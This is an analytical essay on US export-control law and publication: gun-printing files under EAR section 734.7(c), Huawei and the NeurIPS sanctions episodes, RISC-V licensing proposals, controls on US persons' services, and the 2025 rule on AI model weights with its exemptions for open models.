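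Judge Edith Jones, in dissent, thought that "export" meant sending something to another country, not publishing it at home. She wrote that the department had never enforced its munitions controls against an internet posting in nearly forty years. She also considered the licensing scheme an unconstitutional prior restraint, for much the same reasons as Judge Fletcher in *Bernstein*. She played down the danger because many of the files were already online and the world was "awash with small arms". The majority replied that the world was not yet awash with the ability to make untraceable guns with virtually no technical skill.

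In its *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2017), the Department of Justice opposed Supreme Court review, and in January 2018 the Court declined to hear the case. The government had won at every stage so far, but it was preparing to move most civilian guns to the EAR. In July it announced a settlement. Everytown (2020), a gun-control advocacy group, says the administration agreed to exempt Defense Distributed's library of designs from the Munitions List because of the planned move.

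A group of states sued in Seattle, and on July 31, 2018, a federal judge blocked the arrangement, a few days after the files went back online. He set it aside the following year, finding that the State Department had not given Congress the notice the law required or properly explained its change of position.

### The transfer to Commerce

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its half of the plan in May 2018 without proposing any special treatment for gun files. In many of the nearly 3,000 comments it received, people objected that anyone could then post the files freely. BIS reconsidered, and its *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020) moved most non-automatic guns to the Commerce Control List and added section 734.7(c).

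Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia sued on the day the rule appeared, arguing in part that people could easily get around the limits on posting, according to Arms Control Today's *Controversial Firearms Rules Published*. On March 6, 2020, three days before the transfer took effect, a judge ordered the State Department to keep the files under the ITAR. Commerce took control of the guns, but the files for printing them stayed under State Department control for more than a year.

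The Ninth Circuit ended this split in April 2021, holding that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the agencies' decisions. Karn had faced a similar bar when he tried to get his diskette off the Munitions List, but this time the losing side wanted stricter control. BIS took over control of the files on May 26, 2021, according to the Federal Register's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021).

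### What section 734.7(c) covers

Section 734.7(c) applies only if a file meets every part of its description. The file must be software or technology for producing a complete firearm, or its frame or receiver, and the weapon must fall under one of four entries on the Commerce Control List. Files for a barrel or a magazine alone do not qualify. Machine guns and silencers remain under the ITAR, so the State Department's stricter theory still applies to their files.

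Second, someone must have posted the file on the internet. BIS explained that Americans inside the United States could still develop and discuss these files, and could share them with each other by hand or by mail. Sending one privately to a foreigner has never counted as publication, so the usual licence rules apply.

The file must also be in an electronic format. The regulation's two examples are G-code, which lists commands that move a cutting tool or printer head, and AMF, which describes an object's shape for a 3D printer.

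The disputed condition is the last one, which requires the file to be "ready for insertion" into a machine that uses it to make the gun, frame or receiver. A designer normally draws an object in a computer-aided design (CAD) file, and other software then converts the drawing into commands for a particular machine. If "ready" covered only the final commands, a publisher could avoid the control by posting the CAD file, which users could convert in a few clicks.

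BIS closed most of that gap in its guidance. According to the Federal Register notice, publishers need a licence before posting any file that software can turn into working code "with no or minimal additional information or manipulation from the operator(s)". This is a sensible reading of the rule's purpose, but it stretches the wording, since a file that needs converting is not quite ready for insertion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for the Commerce Categories I-III (final rule)* (2021) describes its answers as general guidance, so a court might not follow them. A publisher who is unsure can ask BIS to classify the file.

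| What someone publishes | Status under the EAR |
|---|---|
| G-code for an AR-15 lower receiver, on an open website | Subject to the EAR |
| A CAD file of the receiver that needs only routine conversion | Subject to the EAR, according to BIS guidance |
| A sketch that an engineer would have to redraw as a digital model | Excluded |
| G-code for a barrel alone, on an open website | Excluded |
| The receiver's G-code, printed in a book | Excluded |
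| An article or video explaining how to machine a receiver | Excluded |

A file that meets the description "remains subject to the EAR" after posting. A publisher therefore cannot end the control by posting the file without a licence, although the owner of an ordinary method apparently can end control that way. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision of Firearms License Requirements* undid export restrictions on guns from the year before, but it left this exception in place because it did not amend Part 734.

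### Why BIS left books and discussion alone

In the 2020 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) conceded that the military usefulness of printed guns "is not significant". It worried instead about traffickers, terrorists and other hostile groups making guns that no government had approved or could trace. A file that spares its user the skilled work adds to that danger in a way that another gunsmithing manual does not.

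Controlling the manuals would also have been ineffective. One commenter pointed to the many books, magazine articles, videos and online forums that already explain how firearms work and how to make them. BIS agreed that this information was often widely available and said the rule would not stop anyone from publishing a book or magazine. BIS had another reason for restraint in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which directs it to use controls only as far as necessary and to tailor them to serious threats.

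BIS also chose the narrow wording to survive a First Amendment challenge. It argued that these files are functional because they can cause a machine to turn raw material into a gun, and that limits on spreading functional files do not violate free expression. The State Department had argued much the same about Karn's diskette, but BIS had a better case because it targeted files that a machine could use almost immediately.

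Jones had already criticized the distinction in 2016. She wrote that a CAD file does not direct a computer to do anything and differs from a blueprint only in degree. Somebody has to supply the software, printer and plastic, then assemble the parts. Some of the Liberator's parts needed treatment with acetone before they would work, and the pistol needed a metal firing pin. She was right that the difference is one of degree, but it matters because someone who has never made anything can use a printable file but would need a machinist's skills to use a blueprint.

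### Whether the files are speech

The fullest recent ruling on that question comes from a dispute over state law. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts that New Jersey's attorney general sent Defense Distributed a cease-and-desist letter in 2018, and that the legislature then made it a crime to give digital instructions for printing a gun to anyone without a gun manufacturer's licence. Defense Distributed sued. After years of argument over whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey, the Third Circuit ruled for the state on February 12, 2026.

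In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) accepted that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but not that it covers all code. Anyone claiming its protection must show that the particular use of the code expresses or communicates ideas. Judge Krause disagreed with the Sixth Circuit's comparison of source code to a musical score in *Junger*, because some code has only functional uses, while a score has no purely functional use. She thought aeronautical charts were a closer parallel. Another court had distinguished them from a book about mushrooms because a pilot uses a chart as a tool, much like a compass.

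Under her test, a court considers the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and why. Defense Distributed had not given the court enough detail to apply that test. In its complaint, it listed a mix of file types, including plain text about gun laws that the New Jersey statute clearly did not cover, and asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value. The trial judge had offered it a chance to add detail, but it declined. Krause therefore never decided whether CAD files or machine-ready files are speech.

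The Third Circuit refused in April to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). Defense Distributed (2026) petitioned the Supreme Court in August, arguing that the federal appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code. They do seem to disagree, since the Third Circuit makes the publisher first prove that the code is expressive and the Sixth Circuit in *Junger* did not. The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court* rightly warns against reading the Third Circuit's decision as a finding that gun designs have no protection. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) found some encouragement in it for technology companies, since the court confirmed that code can be speech.

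None of these rulings settles whether section 734.7(c) is constitutional. Under the Third Circuit's test, G-code would be the easiest file type to restrict, because it is usually read by machines. A CAD file that designers exchange, study and modify has a stronger case for being treated as speech. BIS's broad reading of "ready for insertion" therefore extends the rule to CAD files, where control is hardest to defend.

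### Whether the control worked

Both opinions in the 2016 case mention that people could still get the original files from sites such as The Pirate Bay, and Jones noted that designs for six- and eight-shot printed handguns had appeared since. Foreign designers also published their own. In 2020 a group released the FGC-9, a semi-automatic carbine that rebels in Myanmar later built to fight the military government. Its main designer lived in Germany, and American export rules could do little about a design posted from there.

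The controls did affect Defense Distributed. It posted no new files while it waited for the State Department's approval, which kept its milling files for the AR-15 receiver off its website for years. In late 2018 it sold files by post on USB drives and memory cards. It resumed distributing files through its website in 2020, but it now screens visitors to exclude people outside the United States and people in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence, according to Krause. The rules changed how a publisher with a known address behaved and delayed some files that only it held, but they did much less to keep a determined foreigner from finding a printable gun.

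### What a drafter could borrow

BIS wrote section 734.7(c) without a new act of Congress and without changing the publication rule for anything else. It could do the same for other working files, and model weights are the obvious candidate. Someone who downloads a model's weights can load them into free software and run the model on suitable hardware, much as someone with a 3D printer can use a gun file, whereas a reader of a paper about the model has to find the data, write the code and pay for the training run to reproduce it. Like the gun rule, an exception for weights could be written without restricting papers, talks and ordinary discussion.

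But weights would be harder to define than guns. Federal law already said which part of a rifle counts as the firearm, while a drafter would have to decide which models are dangerous enough to cover. Publishers could also post weights in a form that, like a CAD file, needs processing before use. They could post them in pieces, or as a list of differences from another public model, with a short script to put them together. A drafter who foresaw this would put BIS's "minimal manipulation" test in the regulation itself instead of leaving it to guidance. A licence requirement for weights would also obstruct far more harmless activity, because a receiver file has essentially one use, while the same weights can help with homework, a scientific experiment or a cyberattack.

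The gun-file wording would fit a research paper badly, because nobody can produce a model by loading an argument or an equation into a machine. Training code released with the paper comes closer to fitting. It may run without changes, but it can't produce anything like the original model without the data and thousands of chips. AI coding agents are also making it easier to turn a written description into a working program, so a test based on how much work the user still has to do could cover more material each year without any change to its text.

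## Huawei, peer review and RISC-V: when the recipient is a restricted company

The Entity List restricts exports based on who receives them, whereas the special rules for encryption and gun files depend on what a file contains. An American needs a licence to send a listed company such as Huawei even a desk lamp, but the company's engineers can still read and use anything that is public.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society based in New York, misjudged this in 2019.

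### Huawei's reviewers

In mid-May 2019 the Commerce Department added Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and chips, to the Entity List along with 68 of its affiliates. A few days later it issued further rules, one of which mentioned IEEE by name, according to Moura's *IEEE President's Column*. That rule temporarily allowed companies to work with Huawei on 5G standards in bodies such as IEEE. Lawyers could easily infer from this that other work with Huawei was forbidden.

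IEEE decided that Huawei employees could still attend its conferences, submit articles and help write standards. Its only concern was peer review, because editors send reviewers confidential manuscripts, so it told editors to stop using Huawei employees as reviewers for the time being. Editage's *IEEE revokes shortlived ban on Huawei employees from peer reviewing manuscripts* quotes the society's May 29 statement, which said the rules barred Huawei employees from activities "not generally open to the public".

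A screenshot of the instruction spread on Chinese social media. The next day the China Computer Federation suspended cooperation with IEEE's publications division, as siliconindia's *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers* reported. Commerce clarified the rules on May 31, and IEEE dropped the restriction. *A message from the IEEE President* (Moura, 2019), sent on June 2, told members that Huawei employees could again serve as editors and reviewers.

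IEEE said Commerce had confirmed that export controls did not apply to its publication activities, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees to peer review process*. The legal basis is section 734.7(a)(5), which covers submission for publication and makes no exception for reviewers who work for a company on the Entity List. IEEE had reasoned that a confidential manuscript could not be public, but under the EAR it can be.

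The provision had been in force since 2016, so IEEE could have relied on it from the start. But the penalties for a mistake were large, and leaving out a few reviewers must have seemed a minor step until the Chinese researchers objected.

### NeurIPS and a different list

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, made a similar mistake in 2026, this time over Treasury sanctions. On March 23 its foundation released a handbook that tied paper submissions to sanctions compliance, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* explains that the policy linked to a Treasury page covering more restrictions than the conference had to follow. Some of those restrictions concern only investment in a company's shares.

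This banned Huawei and SMIC, a Chinese chip manufacturer, from submitting papers. China's largest federation for science and technology professionals announced a boycott that Friday, as reported in The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. The organisers apologised and corrected the link.

NeurIPS's corrected policy, *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes only "Specially Designated Nationals" (people and organisations whose property the Treasury has blocked) and anyone who represents or is affiliated with them. Sanctions against this group cover services as well as items, and NeurIPS counts peer review, editing and publishing as prohibited services, so the restriction applies even if the paper will be public.

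That may be stricter than necessary. In 2004 the Treasury's sanctions office said that ordinary peer review and copyediting were allowed, though rewriting a paper or co-authoring it with a sanctioned party might not be. However, its guidance arose mainly from embargoes on countries such as Iran, so it may not settle the question for blocked individuals. To know whether it can handle a paper, an organisation therefore has to check which list the author's employer is on.

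### Joint research with a listed company

Researchers can also work directly with a listed organisation. BIS says on its website that a collaboration limited to fundamental research "cannot be subject to the Entity List's licensing requirements". Researchers may need a licence to export anything that is subject to the EAR and falls outside section 734.8, depending on the organisation's entry on the list. Huawei's entry covers every item subject to the EAR.

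Suppose an American university group and a Huawei team in Shenzhen want to shrink language models to run on phones. Both teams are free to publish everything they find.

| What the Americans send to Huawei | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Published papers and open code | No |
| New results that the group is free to publish and intends to publish | No |
| A draft of the joint paper | No |
| A graphics card, or an ordinary laptop | Yes |
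| Secret code that an American company lent to the group | Yes |
| Details that the group has decided to keep out of the paper | Yes |

The equipment rule applies even if the Chinese team needs the graphics card only to repeat an experiment in the paper. Huawei can send its own confidential code to the Americans without a licence from BIS, but they would probably need one to send it back.

The results also lose the exclusion if Huawei pays for the research and keeps the right to block publication. The Americans would then need a licence to give Huawei the results. Even if the collaboration complies with the EAR, the university group could lose its Pentagon funding because of it.

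### An open standard for chips

RISC-V raises the same issue on a larger scale. It is an instruction set architecture, which specifies how software controls a processor. Most laptops use an architecture from Intel and AMD, and nearly all phones use one from the British company Arm. Both are proprietary. RISC-V began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2010, and anyone can use it free of charge, according to *Sustaining Standards Leadership*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. The non-profit that manages it, RISC-V International, has about 4,600 members.

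The specification is on the internet for anyone to read, so it is published under section 734.7. To turn it into a working chip, a company still has to design a processor that carries out the instructions, then find a factory to make it.

BIS can still restrict the manufacture of Huawei's chips. Under section 734.9, some foreign-made products are subject to the EAR if the plant's essential equipment derives from certain American technology and a company such as Huawei is involved in the transaction. Huawei can design a processor around RISC-V without a licence, but a Taiwanese factory that uses such equipment would need one to make the processor for Huawei.

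RISC-V International moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland in March 2020, partly to protect itself from geopolitics, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The specification was already public, so the move did not change its status, but it put the organisation largely out of BIS's reach. CSET concludes that BIS cannot stop the Swiss body from publishing standards or admitting Chinese companies, and that BIS's only clear option is to restrict the Americans who take part.

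### Lawmakers ask for licences

In October 2023 several members of Congress called for that restriction. Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator, accused China of developing open chip architecture to dodge American sanctions. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, said he feared that the laws on export control could not cope with open-source work, in AI as well as in chip design. The Standard's *US China tech war RISC V chip technology emerges as new battleground* reports both statements.

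Eighteen lawmakers wrote to the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, on November 1, arguing that she could require Americans to get a licence before working with China on RISC-V or any other instruction set (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2023). Licensing would show the government who was working with whom and let it stop American companies from passing on expertise.

The lawmakers noted that Chinese membership of the RISC-V organisation had grown sharply since 2018, as Washington tightened its chip controls. China reportedly accounted for half of the RISC-V chips shipped in 2022. A new Chinese industry committee on RISC-V included Huawei's chip-design company, HiSilicon, and the National University of Defense Technology, both on the Entity List.

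The shipment figure in the letter is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers all RISC-V chips, from simple controllers to complex processors. Specialised AI chips usually have in-house instruction sets, as CSET points out, so RISC-V did not yet undermine the controls on them. CSET makes a better case for concern about the future. Ordinary processors will probably exceed BIS's performance thresholds one day, and BIS does not intend to loosen them. If China could no longer import those processors, an open architecture would help it design its own.

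The lawmakers also compared their proposal to existing licences for other chip architectures. The comparison omits the main legal difference, which is that unpublished design technology from a company such as Intel is subject to the EAR and the RISC-V specification is not.

Commerce replied in April 2024 that it was reviewing the risks and whether it had suitable powers to address them. It also wanted to avoid harming American companies in international groups that work on RISC-V, as Nellis reported in *US is reviewing risks of China's use of RISC-V chip technology* (2024). According to CSET, the 2019 controls on Huawei had already driven American companies out of important telecoms standards bodies, and BIS had to create an exemption for standards work and then widen it. BIS issued another rule on standards work in July 2024, and part 734 now excludes some information released for standards-related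 activity.

Senator Warner tried again in September 2025, with a letter to BIS. He said that Chinese firms held nearly half the seats on RISC-V's board, including Huawei and Phytium, which are both on the Entity List (Senator Warner's office, 2025). He accepted that Chinese participation in open standards might be unavoidable, but objected to Chinese companies shaping and controlling the organisations that set them.

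BIS has not adopted the lawmakers' proposal. As of August 2026, its main rule on the activities of Americans did not mention RISC-V, and its large chip rule of November 2026 deals with data centres, chip shipments and manufacturing. American engineers can still develop the open standard alongside Huawei engineers.

### Would a licence requirement help?

American companies that use RISC-V objected to the proposed restrictions. Jack Kang of SiFive, a California start-up, said they "would be like banning us from working on the internet", in a Reuters report carried by Dawn. In an open letter on bunnie studios, *Regarding Proposed US Restrictions on RISC-V*, an American hardware designer wrote that his small business gets tools and designs from the open-source community and contributes its improvements in return. RISC-V International's chief executive, Calista Redmond, defended RISC-V as an open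 standard, and the organisation warned that splitting the standard would produce incompatible products, according to TechCentral.

These people all had a stake in RISC-V, but independent analysts reached similar conclusions. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued that RISC-V is difficult to restrict because nobody controls it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Don't Restrict US Participation in RISC-V Chip Standards Talks, ITIF Says* (2024). CSET expected work on the standard to continue without the Americans. It warned that start-ups might move abroad and that larger companies might return to proprietary architectures that suited them less well.

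The lawmakers are right that an experienced engineer's help is more useful than a specification. Moonshot's work on the Muon optimiser, where the public code was only a starting point, suggests the same is true of AI. But Chinese companies have plenty of chip engineers, and nobody has shown how much they learn from Americans in RISC-V meetings. A licence requirement would burden American members, and we can only guess how it would affect China.

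### Controls on what Americans do

The restriction the lawmakers wanted would regulate conduct, so it would not matter that RISC-V is public. BIS already has a rule of this type in section 744.6 of the EAR (eCFR, *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*).

A "U.S. person" in this rule is an American citizen or permanent resident anywhere, an American company, or anyone physically in the United States. A Chinese engineer on a work visa in California is therefore a U.S. person when the question is whether section 744.6 allows them to take a consulting job, even though they are a foreign person when a colleague explains a controlled method to them.

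US persons need a licence to "support" work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or on missiles, though for some of these the rule applies only in certain countries. In March 2021, BIS extended the rule to cover support for military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries, as described in Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Don't forget expansion under US export controls of restrictions on US persons*. BIS reviews licence applications for such support with a presumption of denial.

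Support includes performing "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" one of these activities. Work can count as support even if the American exports nothing and any items involved are outside the EAR.

Section 744.6 also lets BIS notify Americans that a particular activity needs a licence because it could amount to support. BIS used that power in October 2022 to restrict help for Chinese factories that make advanced chips. Americans now need a licence to ship certain items to those factories or service them there, even if the items are not subject to the EAR. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce official, told Reuters in 2023 that the existing chip rules could provide a legal framework for restricting work on RISC-V. He thought regulating open discussion would be unusual but not impossible.

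To restrict Americans' work on RISC-V, BIS would need different wording from its chip restriction, which expressly excludes published information and fundamental research. The Export Control Reform Act also limits controls on Americans' activities to specific subjects, chiefly weapons and foreign military, security or intelligence services. BIS could plausibly connect advanced chips to weapons, but it would have more trouble connecting a general standard that companies also use in cheap controllers.

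### Help with public AI methods

The exemption for published information applies only to the chip restriction in section 744.6. An American who uses only public methods can therefore still break the basic ban on supporting weapons work and military intelligence.

Suppose a Chinese military signals unit hires an American consultant to train a model that sorts intercepted messages. The consultant uses open code and the published description of Muon, and reveals no secrets. The consultant still needs a licence, which BIS would almost certainly refuse. The same is true if a civilian contractor hires the consultant, and the consultant knows the work is for the unit.

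Working for Huawei does not by itself trigger section 744.6, because the section does not refer to the Entity List. An American could advise Huawei on public methods for a phone assistant without a licence if the advice included no unpublished technology and they did not know of any weapons or military-intelligence use. In July 2024 BIS proposed extending the rule to foreign militaries and security services more generally, but the August 2026 text still covers only military intelligence.

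BIS applied the rule to AI training in its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Americans may need a licence to provide any service that they know may help train a model for a company headquartered in China, if they also know that the model will have a military-intelligence or weapons use. The statement does not exempt services that rely on public methods.

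General-purpose models are the difficult case because a Chinese laboratory may train one model for millions of customers, possibly including a military intelligence agency. Under the EAR, a person can "know" something if they are aware that it is highly probable, and BIS warns exporters not to avoid finding out. An American employee who learns that the laboratory has a contract with such an agency has a serious problem. A general suspicion that somebody in the army will eventually use the model should not be enough, or Americans would need licences for much ordinary work with Chinese companies.

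Posting a paper publicly is not normally a contract, service or employment for a military agency. Read very literally, the words "may assist" could still worry anyone who publishes a method, because intelligence agencies can also read arXiv. But if BIS did apply section 744.6 to publication, it would face the objections to licensing speech raised in *Bernstein*. It has a much stronger case against the paid consultant, who resembles the exporters in the Justice Department's 1981 analysis who had arranged to help a foreign enterprise.

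Open-source projects fall between the two. A maintainer in Seattle might spend an afternoon helping a stranger fix a training program, then notice that the stranger works for a military intelligence institute in Beijing. All the code is public and nobody has paid, but the maintainer may now be providing a service to a prohibited user. The maintainer can leave the code online, but should ask a lawyer before giving more individual help.

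The November 2026 chip rule also extends BIS's control over services through restrictions on hardware. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if they know the centre will provide companies headquartered in China with more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the EAR, and it had supported a bill on remote access that Congress has not passed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. Even if BIS has that authority, the rule depends on who supplies and uses controlled chips, so it does not cover an American who explains a public training method to a Chinese company without supplying computing power.

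## The 2025 rule on model weights and its exemption for open models

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has put AI model weights on the Commerce Control List only once. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created entry 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced closed models. This was the first American export control on AI models, according to Simpson Thacher & Bartlett's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025).

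Most of the rule concerned chips, and the government never enforced any of it. But in drafting the entry on model weights, BIS had to decide how to control secret weights when anyone could download comparable ones. It exempted published models, as it had to unless it changed the publication rule. It also provided that the control on secret models would loosen whenever a better model was published.

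### What entry 4E091 covered

The entry covered a model's "parameters", meaning any values it learns in training, if the developer used 10^26 or more operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it. About 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each running at 40 percent of its peak speed, would take about three months to perform 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning and other later training counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not.

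BIS used training compute as a rough measure of a model's ability because models trained with more compute generally perform better. It promised to consider better measures if they appeared. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. The entry would not have covered those models, although some advanced the frontier.

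In January 2025 the 10^26 threshold was just above the models then in use, and Mondaq reports that BIS did not believe any existing model met the criteria when it issued the rule. BIS reasoned that controlling weaker models would be ineffective because data centres around the world already held them and foreign developers offered their own. It expected the next generation of models to make cyberattacks and weapons development considerably easier.

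The Bureau of Industry and Security chose to control weights because the rest of a model is easier to obtain. Architectures and supporting code are often public, and rivals can reverse engineer much of what isn't public, but producing new weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. Anyone who has the weights can also remove a model's safeguards more easily.

According to the preamble, "proprietary algorithmic advances" make closed models more capable for the same amount of compute, but the entry did not cover those advances. An American company would have needed a licence to send its model's weights to a bank in Brazil, but generally would not have needed one to send the bank the secret method used to train them.

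The licence requirement applied worldwide. BIS would normally approve applications for 18 close partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and would normally refuse all others. Companies headquartered in the United States or in one of those places could receive weights without a licence nearly anywhere outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, if they took specified security measures. An American company could therefore keep its weights in its own data centre in São Paulo, but would need a licence to give them to a Brazilian company. Its foreign employees could work with the weights without a deemed-export licence.

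Customers abroad could still use a controlled model over the internet, because the 2025 rule added no restrictions on that kind of access. BIS has long held that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it on an American server, provided they cannot download it, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

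The entry covered weights that foreigners had trained abroad if the developer had used certain chips or equipment within BIS's jurisdiction, under section 734.9(l), which the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* reproduces. Simpson Thacher & Bartlett point out that a Chinese company would have needed an American licence to transfer such a model to another Chinese company in China. It is hard to see how BIS could have enforced that. In any case, the Chinese company could have published the weights for everyone without a licence.

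### Three exemptions that depended on publication

Note 1 to entry 4E091 exempted any model whose weights were "published" under section 734.7(a). The exemption changed very little, because the E in 4E091 marks the entry as technology, and published technology is already not subject to the EAR. To control open weights, BIS would have had to write an exception to the publication rule, as it did for gun files.

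However, the exemption depends on the terms of the model's licence, according to Mondaq, so a model does not qualify just because people call it open. A licence that bans redistributing the files, for example, would probably disqualify the model.

Note 1 also protected people who build on open models. Fine-tuning produces new weights, which a company may keep secret, and the operations in the original training count towards their total. Without an exemption, a small firm that adapted a very large open model for its own customers could have ended up with a controlled item. BIS exempted the new weights if the added training used no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of a number defined in Note 2, whichever was higher. (Mondaq gives lower limits, of 10^25 operations or 10 percent, but the preamble to the rule has 2 × 10^25 and 25 percent.)

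Note 2 went furthest, because it exempted even closed models that had no connection to an open one. It applied if the developer had trained the closed model with fewer operations than it would take to match the most advanced published model, judged by a combination of widely used benchmarks. The control therefore started at that number of operations or at 10^26, whichever was higher.

BIS let the threshold move because it wanted to reduce the rule's cost to companies with closed models. It also thought nobody would have a reason to steal or divert a closed model if a more powerful one was free to download.

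### A release at 3 × 10^26 operations

Suppose a developer would need 8 × 10^25 operations to match the best published model. That is below 10^26, so Note 2 has no effect and the control starts at 10^26. An American company then publishes a model that it trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. If others would need the same amount to match it, N rises to 3 × 10^26.

| Rival's closed model | Training operations | Before the release | After the release |
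|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 × 10^25 | Not controlled by 4E091 | Not controlled by 4E091 |
| B | 1.5 × 10^26 | Controlled | Not controlled by 4E091 |
| C | 2.8 × 10^26 | Controlled | Not controlled by 4E091 |
| D | 5 × 10^26 | Controlled | Controlled |

Models B and C leave the entry even though their owners have published nothing. Their weights are still secret and so subject to the EAR. The owners need a licence to send them to Huawei but no longer need one to send them to the Brazilian bank. The newly published model is outside the EAR, and Huawei can download it like anyone else.

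Next, a start-up trains the published model further and keeps the result secret. It can add up to 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of N, whichever is larger. Here a quarter of N is larger, at 7.5 × 10^25. If the start-up uses the full allowance, its model will have taken 3.75 × 10^26 operations to train in total and will still be exempt. A company that used the same total to train a model from scratch would need a licence to export it.

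The table applies equally to models from foreign developers, because a model counts as published if it is available to the public, whatever the developer's nationality. A Chinese laboratory could therefore have relaxed a US export control by releasing a strong enough model, without any action by BIS. BIS seems to have been comfortable with this. It expected foreign developers to keep offering more powerful models, which would make controls on models behind the frontier ineffective.

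The owner of B would not have to wait for BIS to announce a new value of N. Companies could classify their own models, relying on BIS guidance or a technical opinion from the Energy Department and the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested models. They could also ask BIS for a classification.

N would have been hard to determine in practice, because it is the number of operations needed to match the published model, which may be fewer than its developer used. If the company in the example had trained its model wastefully and a better team could match it with 2 × 10^26 operations, the entry would no longer cover B but would still cover C.

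Better training methods would also lower N. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, matching the published model would take only 5 × 10^25 operations a year later. Read literally, Note 2 would then put B and C back under control, even though the published model that had released them from control was still online and no weaker. BIS can hardly have intended this, but it does not explain in the preamble whether N should change after a model is published.

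Note 2 compares models by the number of operations used to train them, while the preamble describes the exempt models as "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". A closed model could be exempt under Note 2 but not under the preamble's description if its developer had secret methods that made it better than the best open-weight model despite a smaller training run. The developers of the best closed models are the most likely to have such methods, so this would have been a practical problem for BIS.

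### Why BIS exempted open weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave two factual reasons for exempting open models, along with a judgement about costs and benefits. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also assessed that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones, partly because developers of open models had used less compute and partly because developers of closed models had better secret methods.

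BIS then decided that the benefits of letting people publish weights outweighed the risks "for now". With open weights, small research groups could study safety and work on defences against cyberattacks. Small companies could build products that the large laboratories lacked the expertise to make, and BIS noted that many of the best translation applications came from such companies. Governments and independent researchers could also examine open models for dangers, whereas a closed model is available mainly to its developer, anyone the developer makes a deal with, and anyone who steals it.

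BIS left open whether it would keep the exemption. Citing a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce agency, it said the government would keep monitoring open-weight models and consider what to do "if heightened risks emerge". It did not define heightened risks, so a developer planning a release for the following year could not tell from the rule whether a model's score on a test of hacking or biology would end the exemption.

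Both factual reasons for the exemption describe the models of January 2025, and both would weaken as open models improved. By July 2026, the gap between leading Chinese models and their American rivals was a matter of months, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

As open models got better, the benefits that BIS listed would grow, but so would the dangers. BIS justified its strict policy on closed weights by warning that a terrorist organisation that obtained them could have permanent access to everything the model can do. If a developer published the weights of an equally capable model, terrorists could get the same access without stealing anything. The security argument for controlling a closed model is therefore stronger for an equally capable open one, so only the exemption's benefits can justify it.

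### Whether the exemption emptied the rule

A critic could reasonably question how much the exemption left to control. The people BIS worried about could use the best open model for free. A developer could avoid applying for a licence by publishing its model's weights, and each release of a strong open model would lift the controls on less capable closed models.

In January 2025 the exemption did not weaken the rule much, because BIS knew of no open model above the threshold. Companies about to cross it also had a strong commercial reason to keep their weights secret, since a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to give it away just to avoid export-license paperwork.

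As open models improved, the entry would have come to cover only closed models more capable than the best open one. If the best open model were six months behind, the entry would cover roughly the closed models that had surpassed it in those six months. That may be only a handful, but it includes the most capable models, which BIS thought posed the greatest danger. Such a narrow control can still be useful if a few months' delay matters, as it might in AI.

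The exemption for weaker closed models is the easiest part to defend. If an open model can do everything a closed model can, requiring a licence for the closed one only hurts the company that sells it. The exemption's weak point is its reliance on average benchmark scores. Note 2 would have exempted a closed model that did worse than an open one on general tests, even if it was much better at designing proteins or breaking into computers.

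The exemption for open models themselves is harder to assess. Its defenders can say that control after release would not work, and the preamble supports this factual claim. BIS wrote that if a set of weights were diverted even once, stopping its spread around the world would be difficult. Within a day of a public release, thousands of people may have copies. A licence requirement by then would mostly burden American universities and companies that obey the law.

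But this is an argument against controlling weights after publication, and BIS could have required a licence to publish them, as the gun-file rule does for posting gun files. The decision to publish matters more because nobody can recall the weights if it was a mistake. BIS left that decision to the developer because it thought the benefits of open models still outweighed the risks.

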